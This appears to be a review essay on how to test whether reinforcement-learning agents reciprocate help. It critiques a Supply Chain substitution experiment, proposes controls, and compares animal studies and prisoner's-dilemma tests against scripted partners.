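Bakker and colleagues compared the care matrix from this test with the one from the end of phase 4 in the typical run. They don't report how many episodes the test lasted, how many independently trained groups it covered, or any confidence intervals for it. They average most of their other results over eight runs, and S still varied between those runs at the end of training, so agent 4's response might have varied too. They report replacing an agent only at centre 3, although agents 1 and 2 had also formed a mutual pair. The test isn't in the short conference version.

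The selfish agent differed from the one it replaced both in whether it helped and in its whole training history. Agent 4 might also have been responding to its own broken centre rather than to its partner's behaviour.

### What made mutual help more or less common

Bakker and colleagues also trained new agents in each of several modified versions of the game. They report no substitution test for these versions, so the results show when help became more or less balanced, but not when it became conditional.

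Letting centres repair themselves lowered S and did not significantly raise the group's total reward. The remaining help went mostly upstream, where it directly increases the helper's own reward. With the fastest self-repair mentioned above, a centre stays broken for ten steps on average, and about one new unit enters the chain in that time. An upstream agent therefore loses little if nobody helps it, so it has little reason to help others in order to get help in return.

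Moving the centres further apart raised S instead, and it lowered the group's reward. For this experiment, which had eight runs, the authors straightened the chain, which is normally bent into a circle, and varied the distance between centres. Bakker and colleagues give the range as 2 to 20 tiles on a conference poster.

Their explanation is that agents give up more to help when the walk is longer, so it matters more that the partner returns the favour. At 20 tiles, a round trip takes about 40 steps, and about four new units enter the chain in that time, compared with less than one at 2 tiles. But S can also rise because agents cut back on help that nobody returns, so a higher S does not mean that agents help each other more.

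Agents that always worked at the same centre never learned to help. Bakker and colleagues suggest that they settled for standing on their own tile, which earns some reward straight away. Leaving the tile gives up that reward and gains little unless another agent has already learned to help. Agents that changed places could learn from downstream positions that repairs lead to reward, then use the same skill at centre 1.

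The shape of the chain determined which agents formed pairs. The next table shows the average reward of each agent in three layouts.

| Layout | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splits after centre 1, with centre 2 on one branch and centres 3 and 4 on the other | 125.9 | 4.0 | 55.8 | 48.5 |
| Splits after centre 2, with centres 3 and 4 on separate branches | 135.7 | 116.7 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
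| Splits after centre 1 and rejoins before centre 4 | 119.4 | 31 | 31 | 17 |

In the first layout, nobody is downstream of agent 2, so nobody gains directly from repairing its centre. Its reward of 4.0 is what we would expect for an agent that never gets help. Agents 3 and 4 share a branch and help each other. In the second layout, agents 1 and 2 form a pair, while agents 3 and 4 do not depend on each other and fail to form one. (Agent 1 could earn more than 100 because these layouts evidently received more units than the standard game. The authors' efficiency figures imply about 200 per episode.)

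Results in the third layout varied widely between runs because different pairs of agents ended up helping each other. In most of the eight runs, agent 1 exchanged help with either agent 2 or agent 3, and in one run it did so with both.

Learning agents do not always learn to help each other. In *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025) trained four agents to collect four kinds of berry. Each agent's reward at the end of an episode rose steeply with the number of kinds it had collected. Agents could drop berries in a central area for others to take. They did so early in training, but over 7,000 episodes they learned to hoard, and the rate of dropping fell almost to zero. Dropping a berry brought the giver no immediate return, whereas repairing an upstream centre in Supply Chain does. That may explain why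 agents began helping each other in Supply Chain, though the two games differ in many other ways.

### Later tests with unfamiliar partners

No later study appears to have repeated the substitution in Supply Chain. Researchers have since put unfamiliar partners into many other trained groups, but they usually measure how well the group performs, not whether one agent withdraws help from another.

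*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) and its successor, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), made such mixing a standard test for reinforcement-learning agents. In some of their scenarios, six trained agents meet two newcomers that usually defect. The trained agents do best if they cooperate with one another but not with the newcomers. They can also do well by avoiding the newcomers, so a high score does not show that they would defect in return.

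In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) replaced one member of a group of five language-model agents that shared a limited resource. They trained the replacement on synthetic documents that described AI users as either exploitative or helpful. All 15 groups that received an agent trained on the exploitative descriptions exhausted the resource before the simulation's 12 months ended. With an agent trained on the helpful descriptions, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months. The collapse therefore depended on how the replacement was trained. But one agent can exhaust a shared resource by taking too much, so the collapse alone does not show that the other four became less cooperative.

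A group can also respond to a selfish newcomer by talking with it, without refusing to cooperate. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) added a profit-seeking agent to four language-model agents that had already had three months to settle into sustainable use of a resource. In one example run, the newcomer took a large share at first and then cut back after discussions with the others.

Researchers can avoid introducing an agent with a different training history by keeping the usual partner and changing only its actions. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the researchers overwrote a trained partner's actions during an exchange so that it either took back its own offer or tried to grab the other agent's offer without giving anything in return.

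An agent's training history can change how it reacts to a given partner. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) trained some cooperators alongside learning defectors and others alongside defectors that did not learn, then recombined the agents and measured how tightly the cooperators clustered. When trained defectors replaced random ones, clustering fell by 3.1 (interval 1.7 to 4.6) among cooperators that had trained with them and rose by 20.9 (interval 11.5 to 31.1) among cooperators that had not. Each result had the same direction in all ten independent training runs. In Supply Chain, agent 4 had never trained with the selfish agent at centre 3, so it may have been reacting to an unfamiliar partner as well as to a selfish one.

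## What else could make a partner stop helping, and which controls rule it out?

When a selfish agent took over centre 3, agent 4 stopped repairing that centre. But agent 4's own centre also stayed broken, and its new partner was unfamiliar. Either change could have stopped agent 4 from helping, even if it remembered none of its partner's actions.

### A broken centre or a refusing partner

The extra units that agent 4 gets by repairing centre 3 are worth something to it only if centre 4 works. Agent 4 therefore does well to repair centre 3 while centre 4 works and to leave it alone otherwise. This *own-centre rule* is conditional on something agent 4 can see at that moment, so it needs no memory of who repaired what. Bakker and colleagues describe almost the same rule when they write that agent 4 "only repairs when its own processing center is fixed".

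In the substitution test, the own-centre rule and tit-for-tat produce the same moves. Until centre 4 breaks, agent 3 cannot have refused to help, so an agent following either rule repairs centre 3. Once centre 4 breaks, agent 3, the selfish agent, leaves it broken. A tit-for-tat agent then stops helping because its partner refused, and an own-centre agent stops because its centre is broken. Each centre breaks about once in every four units, so both rules predict about one repair of centre 3 per episode and none after that, and running more episodes would not distinguish them.

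To separate them, an experimenter has to vary what agent 3 does independently of whether centre 4 works. The table lists the four combinations and what agent 4 should do after each the next time centre 3 breaks.

| | Agent 3 tried to repair centre 4 | Agent 3 did not try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centre 4 works | Both rules: help | Tit-for-tat: refuse. Own-centre rule: help |
| Centre 4 is broken | Tit-for-tat: help. Own-centre rule: refuse | Both rules: refuse |

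Ordinary play with a helpful partner mostly produces the top-left case, and the selfish agent produced the bottom-right one. The two rules agree in both cases. The other two cases need an intervention. For the top-right case, the experimenter could switch on the game's existing self-repair setting for centre 4 alone while agent 3 stays selfish. For the bottom-left case, the experimenter could let agent 3 walk to the repair tile as usual but keep the repair from taking effect.

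In the top-right case, agent 4 might go on helping even though it follows something close to tit-for-tat. It trained without self-repair, so it has only seen a centre recover after another agent helped, and it might treat any recovery as help from agent 3. Repairing centre 4 while agent 3 is plainly visible at centre 3 would make this mistake less likely. The bottom-left case is also informative, because an agent should help in return after a failed attempt if it responds to its partner's acts, but not if it responds only to results.

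Training probably favoured the own-centre rule. While centre 4 works, agent 4 loses units by refusing to repair centre 3, and it gets something back only if the refusal makes agent 3 more helpful later. Agent 4 also had little chance to learn what to do when its own centre worked and its partner refused to help, because a refusal normally left its centre broken.

### Other reasons for the help to stop

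Agent 4 may have tried to help and failed, because a repair also needs an agent on the broken centre. The selfish agent had trained with self-repair, so it never had to learn to wait there. If it left when centre 3 broke, agent 4 could have stood on the repair tile without completing a repair, and the care matrix counts only completed repairs. This seems less likely than the broken-centre explanation, since an agent that waits on its tile can process the next unit as soon as its centre recovers. The experimenter could easily check by counting an attempt whenever agent 4 reached the repair tile of a broken centre 3.

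In joint tasks, partners can also adjust to each other as they work, without remembering earlier encounters. Taborsky and Riebli, in *Coaction vs. Reciprocal Cooperation Among Unrelated Individuals in Social Cichlids*, tested pairs of unrelated cichlid fish that could dig out a shelter together or defend their territory against a predator. Each fish's effort depended on the other's, and the two coordinated the timing of their efforts. Similarly, if agent 4 leaves the repair tile because agent 3 hasn't taken up its position, it is responding to what agent 3 is doing now, not to whether agent 3 helped it before.

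An unfamiliar partner could also have disrupted agent 4's behaviour. Agent 4 had trained in a population of eight, so it was used to changes of partner, but all eight had learned in the same environment. Animals can react strongly to strangers that have not yet helped or refused. Vampire bats feed hungry roost-mates by regurgitating blood. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, describe five females that they caught at sites 20 to 90 kilometres apart and housed together. The researchers fasted the bats in three experiments and never saw one feed another. The bats did not even beg until day 21. A biologist who swapped a familiar bat for a stranger would therefore see food sharing stop, even if the stranger was generous.

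Unfamiliarity can also increase cooperation. Cleaner fish cooperate by feeding against their own preference, and in *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males*, Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2012) found that females did this more with a strange male than with their usual partner. They attribute this to males being more aggressive towards unfamiliar females. We therefore can't correct for unfamiliarity by assuming that a stranger always lowers cooperation by a fixed amount.

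Agent 4 may also have stopped helping everyone. The own-centre rule predicts this, because agent 4 gains nothing from repairing centres 1 or 2 either while centre 4 is broken. Generalised reciprocity also predicts it if nobody else is helping agent 4. Tit-for-tat towards each partner predicts that only the help to agent 3 will fall. But agents 1 and 2 already repaired each other's centres, so agent 4 may have had few chances to help them. The experimenter would have to create more chances, for example by keeping agent 2 away from centre 1 during some of centre 1's breakdowns, and do the same with the original agent 3 for comparison.

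### Matching controls to explanations

The next table pairs each explanation with a proposed control. Bakker and colleagues ran none of these controls, so the last two columns contain predictions.

| Proposed control | Rival explanation | If the rival is right | If agent 4 plays tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The experimenter repairs centre 4 while agent 3 stays selfish | Agent 4 responds to its own broken centre | Agent 4 keeps repairing centre 3 | Agent 4 stops repairing centre 3 |
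| Hold agent 3 on its tile whenever centre 3 breaks, and count attempts | Agent 3 was out of position, so repairs failed | Agent 4 attempts repairs, and they now succeed | After the first refusal, agent 4 makes no attempts |
| Substitute an unfamiliar agent that helps | Any stranger disrupts agent 4 | Help falls | Help continues |
| Keep the original agent 3 and block only its repairs of centre 4 | Something else about the selfish agent stopped the help | Help continues | Help stops |
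| Reset agent 4's memory just before it chooses | Agent 4 responds to something it can see now | Agent 4 still refuses | Agent 4 helps, as it would at the start |
| Give agent 4 chances to help agents 1 and 2 | Agent 4 stops helping everyone | Help to all three falls | Only help to agent 3 falls |
| Let agent 3 start helping again | The withdrawal is permanent | Agent 4 still refuses | Agent 4 resumes helping |

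Some of these controls are weak alone. If the experimenter only blocks agent 3's repairs, centre 4 stays broken, and the own-centre rule again predicts that agent 4 will stop helping. A better control keeps the original agent 3, blocks only its repairs of centre 4, and has the experimenter repair centre 4 instead. Agent 4 then has a familiar partner and a working centre, and the main thing missing is agent 3's help. If agent 4 still stopped repairing centre 3, neither a broken centre nor an unfamiliar partner could explain why.

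Naef and Taborsky (2020), in *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, ran an experiment of this kind on a cichlid whose subordinates help raise the breeders' young, possibly in return for being allowed to stay in the group. Earlier experiments could not separate punishment of idle subordinates from the effects of disrupting the group. Naef and Taborsky left the groups together and controlled whether subordinates could perform each of two kinds of help, in all four combinations. The fish regulated the two kinds of help differently. Removing a subordinate entirely would stop both kinds of help at once, along with everything else that fish does.

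Bakker and colleagues trained eight groups independently, so they could have used an agent from another group as a helpful substitute, after checking that it repaired centre 4 when it worked at centre 3. Because the selfish and helpful substitutes would both be strangers, comparing them would show the effect of helping more clearly than a comparison with the original partner. Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky (2012) made this kind of comparison in *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor*. Fourteen rats each met a cooperative partner and a defecting one in alternation, and gave more food to the cooperative one.

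Experimenters can reset memory only in an artificial agent. Agent 4 stores its memory in a recurrent layer of 128 units, which the experimenter can return to its starting values at any step. The reset is useful only while centre 4 works. If centre 4 is broken, even an agent with no memory can see that nobody has repaired it, and a tit-for-tat agent might take this as evidence of a refusal.

Resetting agent 4's memory could also interfere with ordinary behaviour, such as finding the way to the repair tile. The experimenter should therefore reset the memory after agent 3 has helped as well as after it has refused. If agent 4 stops helping in both cases, the reset itself may be the cause. A less disruptive test would replace agent 4's memory with one recorded in an episode where agent 3 had helped, without changing anything agent 4 can see.

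### Sticklebacks, mirrors and shoaling

Biologists faced a similar problem with fish that approach predators. When a pike stalks a shoal of minnows, individual minnows swim to within four to six body lengths of it, wait a few seconds and return, having learned how dangerous it is. Two fish that inspect the pike together learn about as much as one would alone, and each runs half the risk of being eaten. But whichever fish moves forward next has to rely on the other to follow.

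In 1987 Manfred Milinski let single three-spined sticklebacks approach a live predator beside a mirror. In one arrangement the reflection kept pace with the fish, like a cooperating partner, and in another it fell behind, like a defecting one. Milinski, Külling and Kettler (1990) report in *Tit for Tat* that the sticklebacks behaved as tit-for-tat predicts and that Lee Dugatkin soon found almost the same thing in guppies.

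Shoaling is a simpler explanation. Fish that like to stay close together will go further forward with a companion that keeps pace and turn back sooner with one that falls behind. They would be responding to where the companion is now, just as an own-centre agent responds to whether its centre works now.

Stephens and colleagues (1997), in *On the Spurious Occurrence of Tit-for-Tat in Pairs of Predator-Approaching Fish*, tested this explanation with mosquitofish and a predatory sunfish. They first reproduced the mirror effect, in which fish came closer to the predator when the mirror stood parallel to their path. They then measured the two simpler tendencies separately, by observing how closely the fish stayed together with no predator in view and how they moved towards a predator with no companion in view. The two tendencies added together could account for how often real pairs made tit-for-tat-like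 movements. The researchers concluded that predator inspection in shoaling fish is probably a *by-product mutualism*, in which each animal does what is best for itself anyway and the other happens to benefit.

The same method would work in Supply Chain. An experimenter could keep agent 3's behaviour fixed and measure how often agent 4 repairs centre 3 when agent 4's own centre works and when it is broken. The experimenter could then use those two rates to predict how much agent 4 would withdraw its help in the substitution test. If the prediction matched the result, the test would provide no further evidence of tit-for-tat.

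Milinski, Külling and Kettler had already tried to rule out a response to the companion's present position. They put a test stickleback in a tank with a trout at one end and a trained stickleback behind a one-way mirror on each side. Both trained fish swam towards the trout and back, but an opaque partition hid one of them for the second half of the approach, so it appeared to stop halfway. The test fish saw each companion four times. They then added a second partition, so that both companions appeared to stop halfway, and ran four more trials with each. They used 48 test fish, each only once.

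In the training runs, the test fish went closer to the trout with the companion that swam the whole way. The researchers acknowledge that the test fish could have been following it. The test runs rule that out, because both companions stopped at the same distance. In the second and third of these runs, the test fish still tended to go closer with the former cooperator. They also turned back more slowly with it in the first two, and after that treated both companions alike. Because the test fish kept favouring a partner that had just defected, Milinski and colleagues suggested that they might be playing tit-for-two-tats.

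So the fish seem to have carried something over from training, and shoaling alone does not explain their behavior. But each companion always appeared on the same side of the tank, so the researchers could not rule out that the fish had learned a side rather than remembered the partner's conduct. The evidence is also mixed on whether sticklebacks can tell one another apart. *Three-spined sticklebacks recognize familiar individuals by facial recognition* reports evidence that they can, but mentions another recent study that found none.

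Flycatchers might join their neighbours in mobbing owls for reasons other than reciprocity. The review *Game theory in biology* points out that parents with a nest nearby often start the mobbing, that birds who join later face less risk and gain more from a large mob, and that many joiners belong to other species. This explains why a bird might join without expecting anything in return, but not why the test pairs in the experiment by Krams and colleagues chose to help the neighbours who had helped them.

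### Blocking donations between vampire bats

Vampire bats became a textbook example of reciprocity after Wilkinson's *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (1984) reported that food sharing depended on both relatedness and the opportunity to return the favour. In an experiment with nine captive bats, he kept one hungry each night and then returned it to the others, which had fed. On six occasions the hungry bat could have received blood from an unrelated bat it had fed earlier, and on four of them it did. This was more than chance would predict, but six occasions is a very small sample.

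Other biologists proposed that bats feed non-relatives because they mistake them for kin, because they help everyone in the group, or because hungry bats pester them. In *Food sharing in vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson (2013) tested these ideas over two years by fasting 20 captive bats, and recorded 204 donations. How much one bat gave another depended on how much it received from that bat. Relatedness made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. About 64 per cent of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, close to the 67 per cent expected if bats showed no preference for kin. Pestering was an unlikely explanation because donors usually approached first.

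But these results measure long-term symmetry, and help can be symmetric without being conditional, as the care reciprocity score in Supply Chain showed. Carter and Wilkinson also checked whether a bat's donation depended on what it had recently received from the same partner. The correlation was weak (0.28) and appeared only after they controlled for how much the hungry bat received in total. Hungry bats had about four donors per trial, so the bats were not exchanging help in isolated pairs. In their review the same year, Carter and Wilkinson wrote that no experiment had yet tested whether bats give less to a partner that researchers have made unable to return the help.

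They soon ran an experiment close to this, described in *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (2015). They fasted 14 females one at a time and measured the food these females received from 28 possible donors before, during and after a treatment period. During the treatment, they prevented past donors from giving by either fasting them at the same time or removing them. The females received less food when the researchers blocked a past donor than when they blocked another bat, so donors were not interchangeable.

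The treatment made donors' contributions more variable, which Carter and Wilkinson took as a possible sign that bats respond in different ways when a partner can't reciprocate. *National Geographic* (2015) reported that many relationships survived, and that donors that had been unable to feed their neighbours gave even more once they had a meal to share. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last act, so a bat following it would cut off a partner that failed to give. The results seem to fit better with Wilkinson's view that bats add up their dealings with one another over a long time.

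However, a bat with an empty stomach is unable to help, and its partner may know this. Norway rats adjust their help to a partner's current hunger, apparently by smell, and *The smell of hunger* suggests that vampire bats may use odour too. If bats can tell inability from refusal, this experiment did not test how they respond to refusal. Fasting a donor also makes it hungry, and hunger affects who gets fed. *Principles of cooperation across systems* uses vampire bats as an example of *need-based transfers*, in which animals help those who most need it at the time, without needing a record of past favours.

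The same problem could arise when the experimenter blocks agent 3. If agent 3 walks to centre 4 and the experimenter then prevents the repair, agent 4 sees a partner that tried to help. To imitate a refusal, the experimenter should keep agent 3 from setting out, and might run both versions to see whether agent 4 responds differently.

The bats may have another way to protect themselves against selfish partners. Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, introduced unfamiliar females to one another and found that those who came to share food had first groomed each other at an increasing rate. A bat loses little by grooming a stranger, so it could use grooming to find out how the stranger behaves before giving up a meal. A test that measured only food sharing would miss this earlier grooming.

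### Cooperation without tit-for-tat

Agents 3 and 4 could keep helping each other even if neither played tit-for-tat. Suppose agent 4 follows the own-centre rule and agent 3 repairs centre 4 every time it breaks. Agent 3 has good reason to, since agent 4 will not repair centre 3 otherwise. Help then goes both ways, and it stops when a selfish agent replaces agent 3. This pair would produce the same results that Bakker and colleagues took as evidence of reciprocity.

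Replacing agent 4 with a selfish agent would test the other member of the pair, agent 3. If agent 3 kept repairing centre 4, its help would be unconditional. Agents changed places between episodes during training, so a single network may well have learned to help unconditionally at one centre and conditionally at the other.

The own-centre rule gives agent 3 a reason to help only while centre 4 depends on agent 3 for repairs. Suppose repairing centre 4 lowers agent 3's reward by c, and agent 4's help in return raises it by b. If agent 3 stays at home, someone else repairs centre 4 with probability q, and agent 4 then helps anyway. Agent 3 gains b − c by helping and qb on average by staying at home, so helping is better only if q is less than 1 − c/b. With c = 2 and b = 4, the limit is ½. The same limit applies to how often generous tit-for-tat can safely forgive, because in both cases a partner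 that refuses still receives help with some probability. A tit-for-tat agent that knew who had repaired its centre would refuse to help agent 3 after it stayed at home, whatever q was.

Self-repair raises q, which may partly explain why help became less balanced when Bakker and colleagues let centres repair themselves. But tit-for-tat agents would also have needed less help from each other.

An agent that follows the own-centre rule can also fail to return help it has just received. If agent 3 repairs centre 4 and the next unit breaks it again, which happens one time in four, agent 4 stops helping until somebody repairs the centre again. A tit-for-tat agent would still return agent 3's repair.

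The rule does worst when both agents follow it. If centres 3 and 4 are both broken, neither agent helps, and both centres stay broken for the rest of the episode unless a third agent repairs one. About 100 units enter in an episode, and a single unit breaks both centres one time in sixteen if nobody repairs centre 3 in between. Two tit-for-tat agents that had each helped last time would repair both centres. Since an appreciable number of units did reach the sink by the end of training, at least one of the two agents probably helped while its own centre was broken.

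## What do tests against scripted partners show?

In Supply Chain, a partner that refuses to help also leaves a centre broken, so an agent might be responding to the refusal or to the broken centre. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no centres to break. An experimenter can freeze a trained agent, choose every move its partner makes, and count how often the agent defects. The simplest scripts are AllD, which always defects, and AllC, which always cooperates. If the agent defects more often against AllD than against AllC, its behaviour depends on its partner's moves, because those moves are the only difference between the two games.

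### Ten rounds against AllD and AllC

The table shows how often each rule would defect in ten rounds against each partner if it made no mistakes. The figures for generous TFT are averages.

| Agent's rule | Defections against AllD | Defections against AllC | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFT | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Grim trigger | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Suspicious TFT | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 8 | 0 | 8 |
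| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Generous TFT (g = ½) | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| AllC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AllD | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Against AllD, TFT cooperates once and then defects nine times, while win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS) alternates between cooperating and defecting. AllC and AllD score 0 on the difference because they treat every partner the same way. The difference therefore separates these unconditional rules from the conditional ones in the table.

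TFT, grim and suspicious TFT all score 9, so the score does not single out TFT. Neither AllD nor AllC returns to cooperation after defecting, which is the move that would separate TFT from grim. After the opening move, an agent that starts by cooperating uses only p_CD and p_DD against AllD. Against AllC it uses only p_CC, unless it defects at some point.

If the agent defects against AllC, the score can be badly misleading. A WSLS agent that opens with a defection keeps defecting against AllC for all ten rounds but defects only five times against AllD, so its score is 5 − 10 = −5. A grim agent that opens the same way defects in every round of both games and scores 0. An accidental defection early in the game against AllC distorts the score in a similar way, so the experimenter needs to look at the moves as well as the totals.

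Averages can mislead too. A mean difference of 4.5 over ten training runs could come from ten generous TFT agents, or from five TFT agents and five AllC agents. Looking at individual games helps tell strategies apart. WSLS defects against AllD exactly five times, in alternate rounds, while the count for generous TFT varies between games with a standard deviation of 1.5.

For one family of rules, the difference has an exact meaning. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study *reactive* rules, which ignore the agent's own last move. A reactive agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected. Wolfe and Plotkin call r = p − q its degree of reciprocity, and for these rules r equals the reciprocity contrast. In ten rounds the agent has nine chances to respond, so the expected difference is

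9(1 − q) − 9(1 − p) = 9r

whatever its opening move. Dividing the difference by 9 gives the wrong answer for other rules. For grim it gives 1, when the true contrast is ½, and for WSLS it gives 0.56, when the true contrast is 0.

The value of r also determines whether a selfish partner has any reason to cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin show that, in games with no foreseeable end, such a partner does better by cooperating with a reactive agent when r is greater than c/b. With the payoffs used so far, c/b is ½, which corresponds to a difference of 4.5. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, r has to exceed 0.56 and the difference has to exceed 5. The limit on how often generous TFT can safely forgive is one case of this general rule, with r = 1 − g.

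### Training with uncertain friends

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, used this difference, with the same payoffs and ten-round test games. Baker, who worked at OpenAI, published the study a year before the Supply Chain experiment. He wanted a way to train agents to cooperate without leaving them open to exploitation.

Selfish learning agents often end up defecting against each other, so they never meet the variety of partners that would teach them to respond to how a partner behaves. To create that variety, Baker randomly divided the agents into groups at the start of each training episode and had the members of each group share rewards. Two agents were in the same group half the time.

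Within a group, each agent's reward was a weighted average of its own payoff and the other members' payoffs, with weights drawn at random. Suppose an agent puts weight w on its partner's payoff and 1 − w on its own. Cooperating costs it 2 and gives its partner 4, so its reward changes by

4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2

and it gains by cooperating at once if w is greater than 1/3. Baker's random weights exceed this in three sharing episodes out of four.

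Each agent saw the weights with random error and was told how large the error was likely to be. The program drew this uncertainty separately for each agent, between 0 and a maximum, σ_max, so one agent might know almost exactly how much reward the two shared while the other had little idea. Baker hypothesized that an agent that cannot tell friend from foe will learn to judge the other agent by how cooperative it is.

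The agents had recurrent networks and saw both players' last moves and the round number. They did not know when the episode would end, and every round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last. For the tests, Baker removed the sharing and the errors, and the agents could see this in their observations, so they were playing the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. They had no reason to defect in round ten, because they did not know it was the last.

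Agents trained without sharing ended up defecting against each other. Agents trained with random sharing learned to cooperate in self-play, and did so sooner when σ_max was higher. They also defected more against AllD than against AllC, so their cooperation was conditional. This reciprocity was less stable when agents were trained with sharing but without uncertainty. Baker averaged ten independent training runs for each setting, so the result depends less on one lucky run than the result of the substitution test in Supply Chain does.

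The evidence supports Baker's description of these agents as reciprocal, but not the narrower claim that they play tit-for-tat. In another experiment, on how to draw the weights, Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against AllD than against AllC. By this criterion, reciprocity emerged faster when agents in a group shared unequally and σ_max was higher. It never emerged when they shared equally and had no uncertainty.

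One extra defection is a lenient criterion, because an agent can meet it and count as reciprocal while still rewarding a partner for defecting. For example, a generous TFT agent that forgave eight defections out of nine would meet it on average. AllD would collect 4 from that agent in nine rounds out of ten, for a total of 36, while a partner that always cooperated would earn 20.

### Cooperating in self-play and with a defector

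Baker also varied what the two agents knew about the sharing and kept σ_max at 0.5. The results show why cooperation in self-play is not enough evidence of tit-for-tat.

| Uncertainty and readings | Self-play | Reciprocity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn separately for each agent | Cooperation | Strong |
| Same uncertainty, different readings | Cooperation | Weaker, and agents often cooperated with AllD |
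| Same uncertainty, same readings | Defection | None |

Like the standard agents, agents with the same uncertainty but different readings learned to cooperate with each other. Only the games against AllD showed that they often kept cooperating with a partner that had defected every time.

When both agents had the same reading, they never learned to reciprocate. This fits Baker's hypothesis, because an agent can't learn anything new about the sharing from the moves of a partner that has seen the same information.

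Baker also found that reciprocity was much more stable when, during training, each agent had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a randomly chosen earlier version. A likely reason is that earlier versions defect more, so agents that cooperate with their current partners still get practice responding to defection.

Test results can also depend on what the agents are told. Baker reports anecdotally that agents generally did better in most environments when their observations indicated maximum uncertainty, even though the test involved no sharing and no errors. The same frozen policy might therefore score differently under a different set of instructions.

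### Watching a stranger, remembering a friend

TFT is a form of direct reciprocity. Under *indirect reciprocity*, an agent responds to how its partner has treated others, so it can refuse to help a known defector at their first meeting. This distinction requires at least three players, so Baker trained agents in groups of three, with two chosen at random to play each round while the third watched. Each agent kept a random identity code throughout an episode so that the others could recognize it. Episodes lasted 20 rounds on average.

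In the first test, *Hold Out*, Baker replaced one of the three agents with AllD or AllC. The focal agent watched this fixed player play against the third agent, and played against the fixed player itself only in the final round. TFT would cooperate with either fixed player in that round because it would be their first meeting. Baker's agents defected against AllD much more often than against AllC, so they were using what they had seen. Agents trained selfishly, or with sharing but no uncertainty, did not learn to do this.

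But an agent could pass Hold Out without keeping track of who did what. When AllD is in the group, the focal agent sees a lot of defection, and it could become less cooperative towards everyone. Baker's second test, *Prior Rapport*, makes the focal agent choose between two partners within the same episode. The focal agent first plays a few rounds with another trained agent, its familiar partner. It then watches the familiar partner play AllD, and finally plays both of them. Ideally, it cooperates with the familiar partner and defects against AllD.

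The next table shows how an agent following each of several simple rules would act when it first meets each player in the final stage. This assumes that the trained agents cooperate with cooperators and that the familiar partner ends up defecting against AllD.

| Focal agent's rule | Hold Out | Prior Rapport |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TFT with each partner separately | Cooperates with AllD and AllC | Cooperates with both |
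| Copy what this player last did to anyone | Defects only against AllD | Defects against both |
| Defect after seeing anyone defect | Defects only against AllD | Defects against both |
| Copy what this player last did to me, or to others if we have never met | Defects only against AllD | Cooperates with the familiar partner, defects against AllD |

Only the last rule, which combines direct and indirect reciprocity, gets Prior Rapport right. The rule that copies a player's last move towards anyone tracks individuals perfectly but still fails, because when the familiar partner retaliates against AllD, the rule retaliates against the familiar partner.

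Baker's agents cooperated more with the familiar partner than with AllD, by up to 60 per cent in some training runs, but "by no means perfectly". They did so only if their training had included uncertainty and frequent games against earlier versions of themselves. Baker later allowed negative weights on other agents' payoffs, so that some agents were rewarded when others did badly, and reports that reputation then emerged much more reliably.

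Even if the focal agent gets a perfect score in Prior Rapport, it might just prefer partners it knows, since it has played the familiar partner before and has never played AllD. Replacing AllD with AllC would test this. If the focal agent still favoured the familiar partner, its preference would not depend on how the newcomer had behaved.

### Agents that work out the best reply

Recent studies use many more scripts than AllD and AllC, and they reveal a type of agent that Baker's measure can miss. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained agents against fixed memory-one rules with five randomly drawn probabilities. Each episode lasted 100 rounds, and the agents had to work out what kind of opponent they faced from the moves alone. In tests against particular rules, the agents quickly settled on the best reply within the episode.

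Such an agent is highly responsive to its partner, but its behaviour differs from TFT once it has identified the script.

| Scripted partner | TFT agent | Agent that finds the best reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AllD | Defects | Defects |
| AllC | Cooperates | Defects |
| TFT | Cooperates | Cooperates, if it values later rounds enough |

Defecting is the best reply to both AllC and AllD, so after the first few rounds this agent's AllD-minus-AllC difference is about 0, the same as for an agent that ignores its partner. Testing both agents against a scripted TFT partner distinguishes them, because this agent then has something to gain from cooperating.

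The agent's discount factor, which sets how much it values later rounds, also affects this comparison. Garrido-Merchán calculates the value of different replies to a TFT opponent with the common payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0). With a discount factor of 0.6, alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 7.81 and always cooperating is worth 7.5, so a good learner will alternate. With a discount factor of 0.8, alternating is worth 13.9 and always cooperating is worth 15, so it will cooperate. Two studies may therefore find different levels of cooperation because their agents differ in memory or discount factor, even if their learning methods are equally good.

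Weis and colleagues also froze an agent that had learned to find best replies and trained a new agent against it, in place of a scripted opponent. The new agent learned to *extort* the frozen one, pushing it to cooperate on unequal terms and taking the larger share of the reward. AllC and AllD could not have revealed this weakness, because neither adjusts its play to exploit how the agent adapts. The same procedure would be a demanding test for an agent that seems to play TFT. If the agent does play TFT, and the game is likely enough to continue, an opponent trained against it should learn to cooperate.

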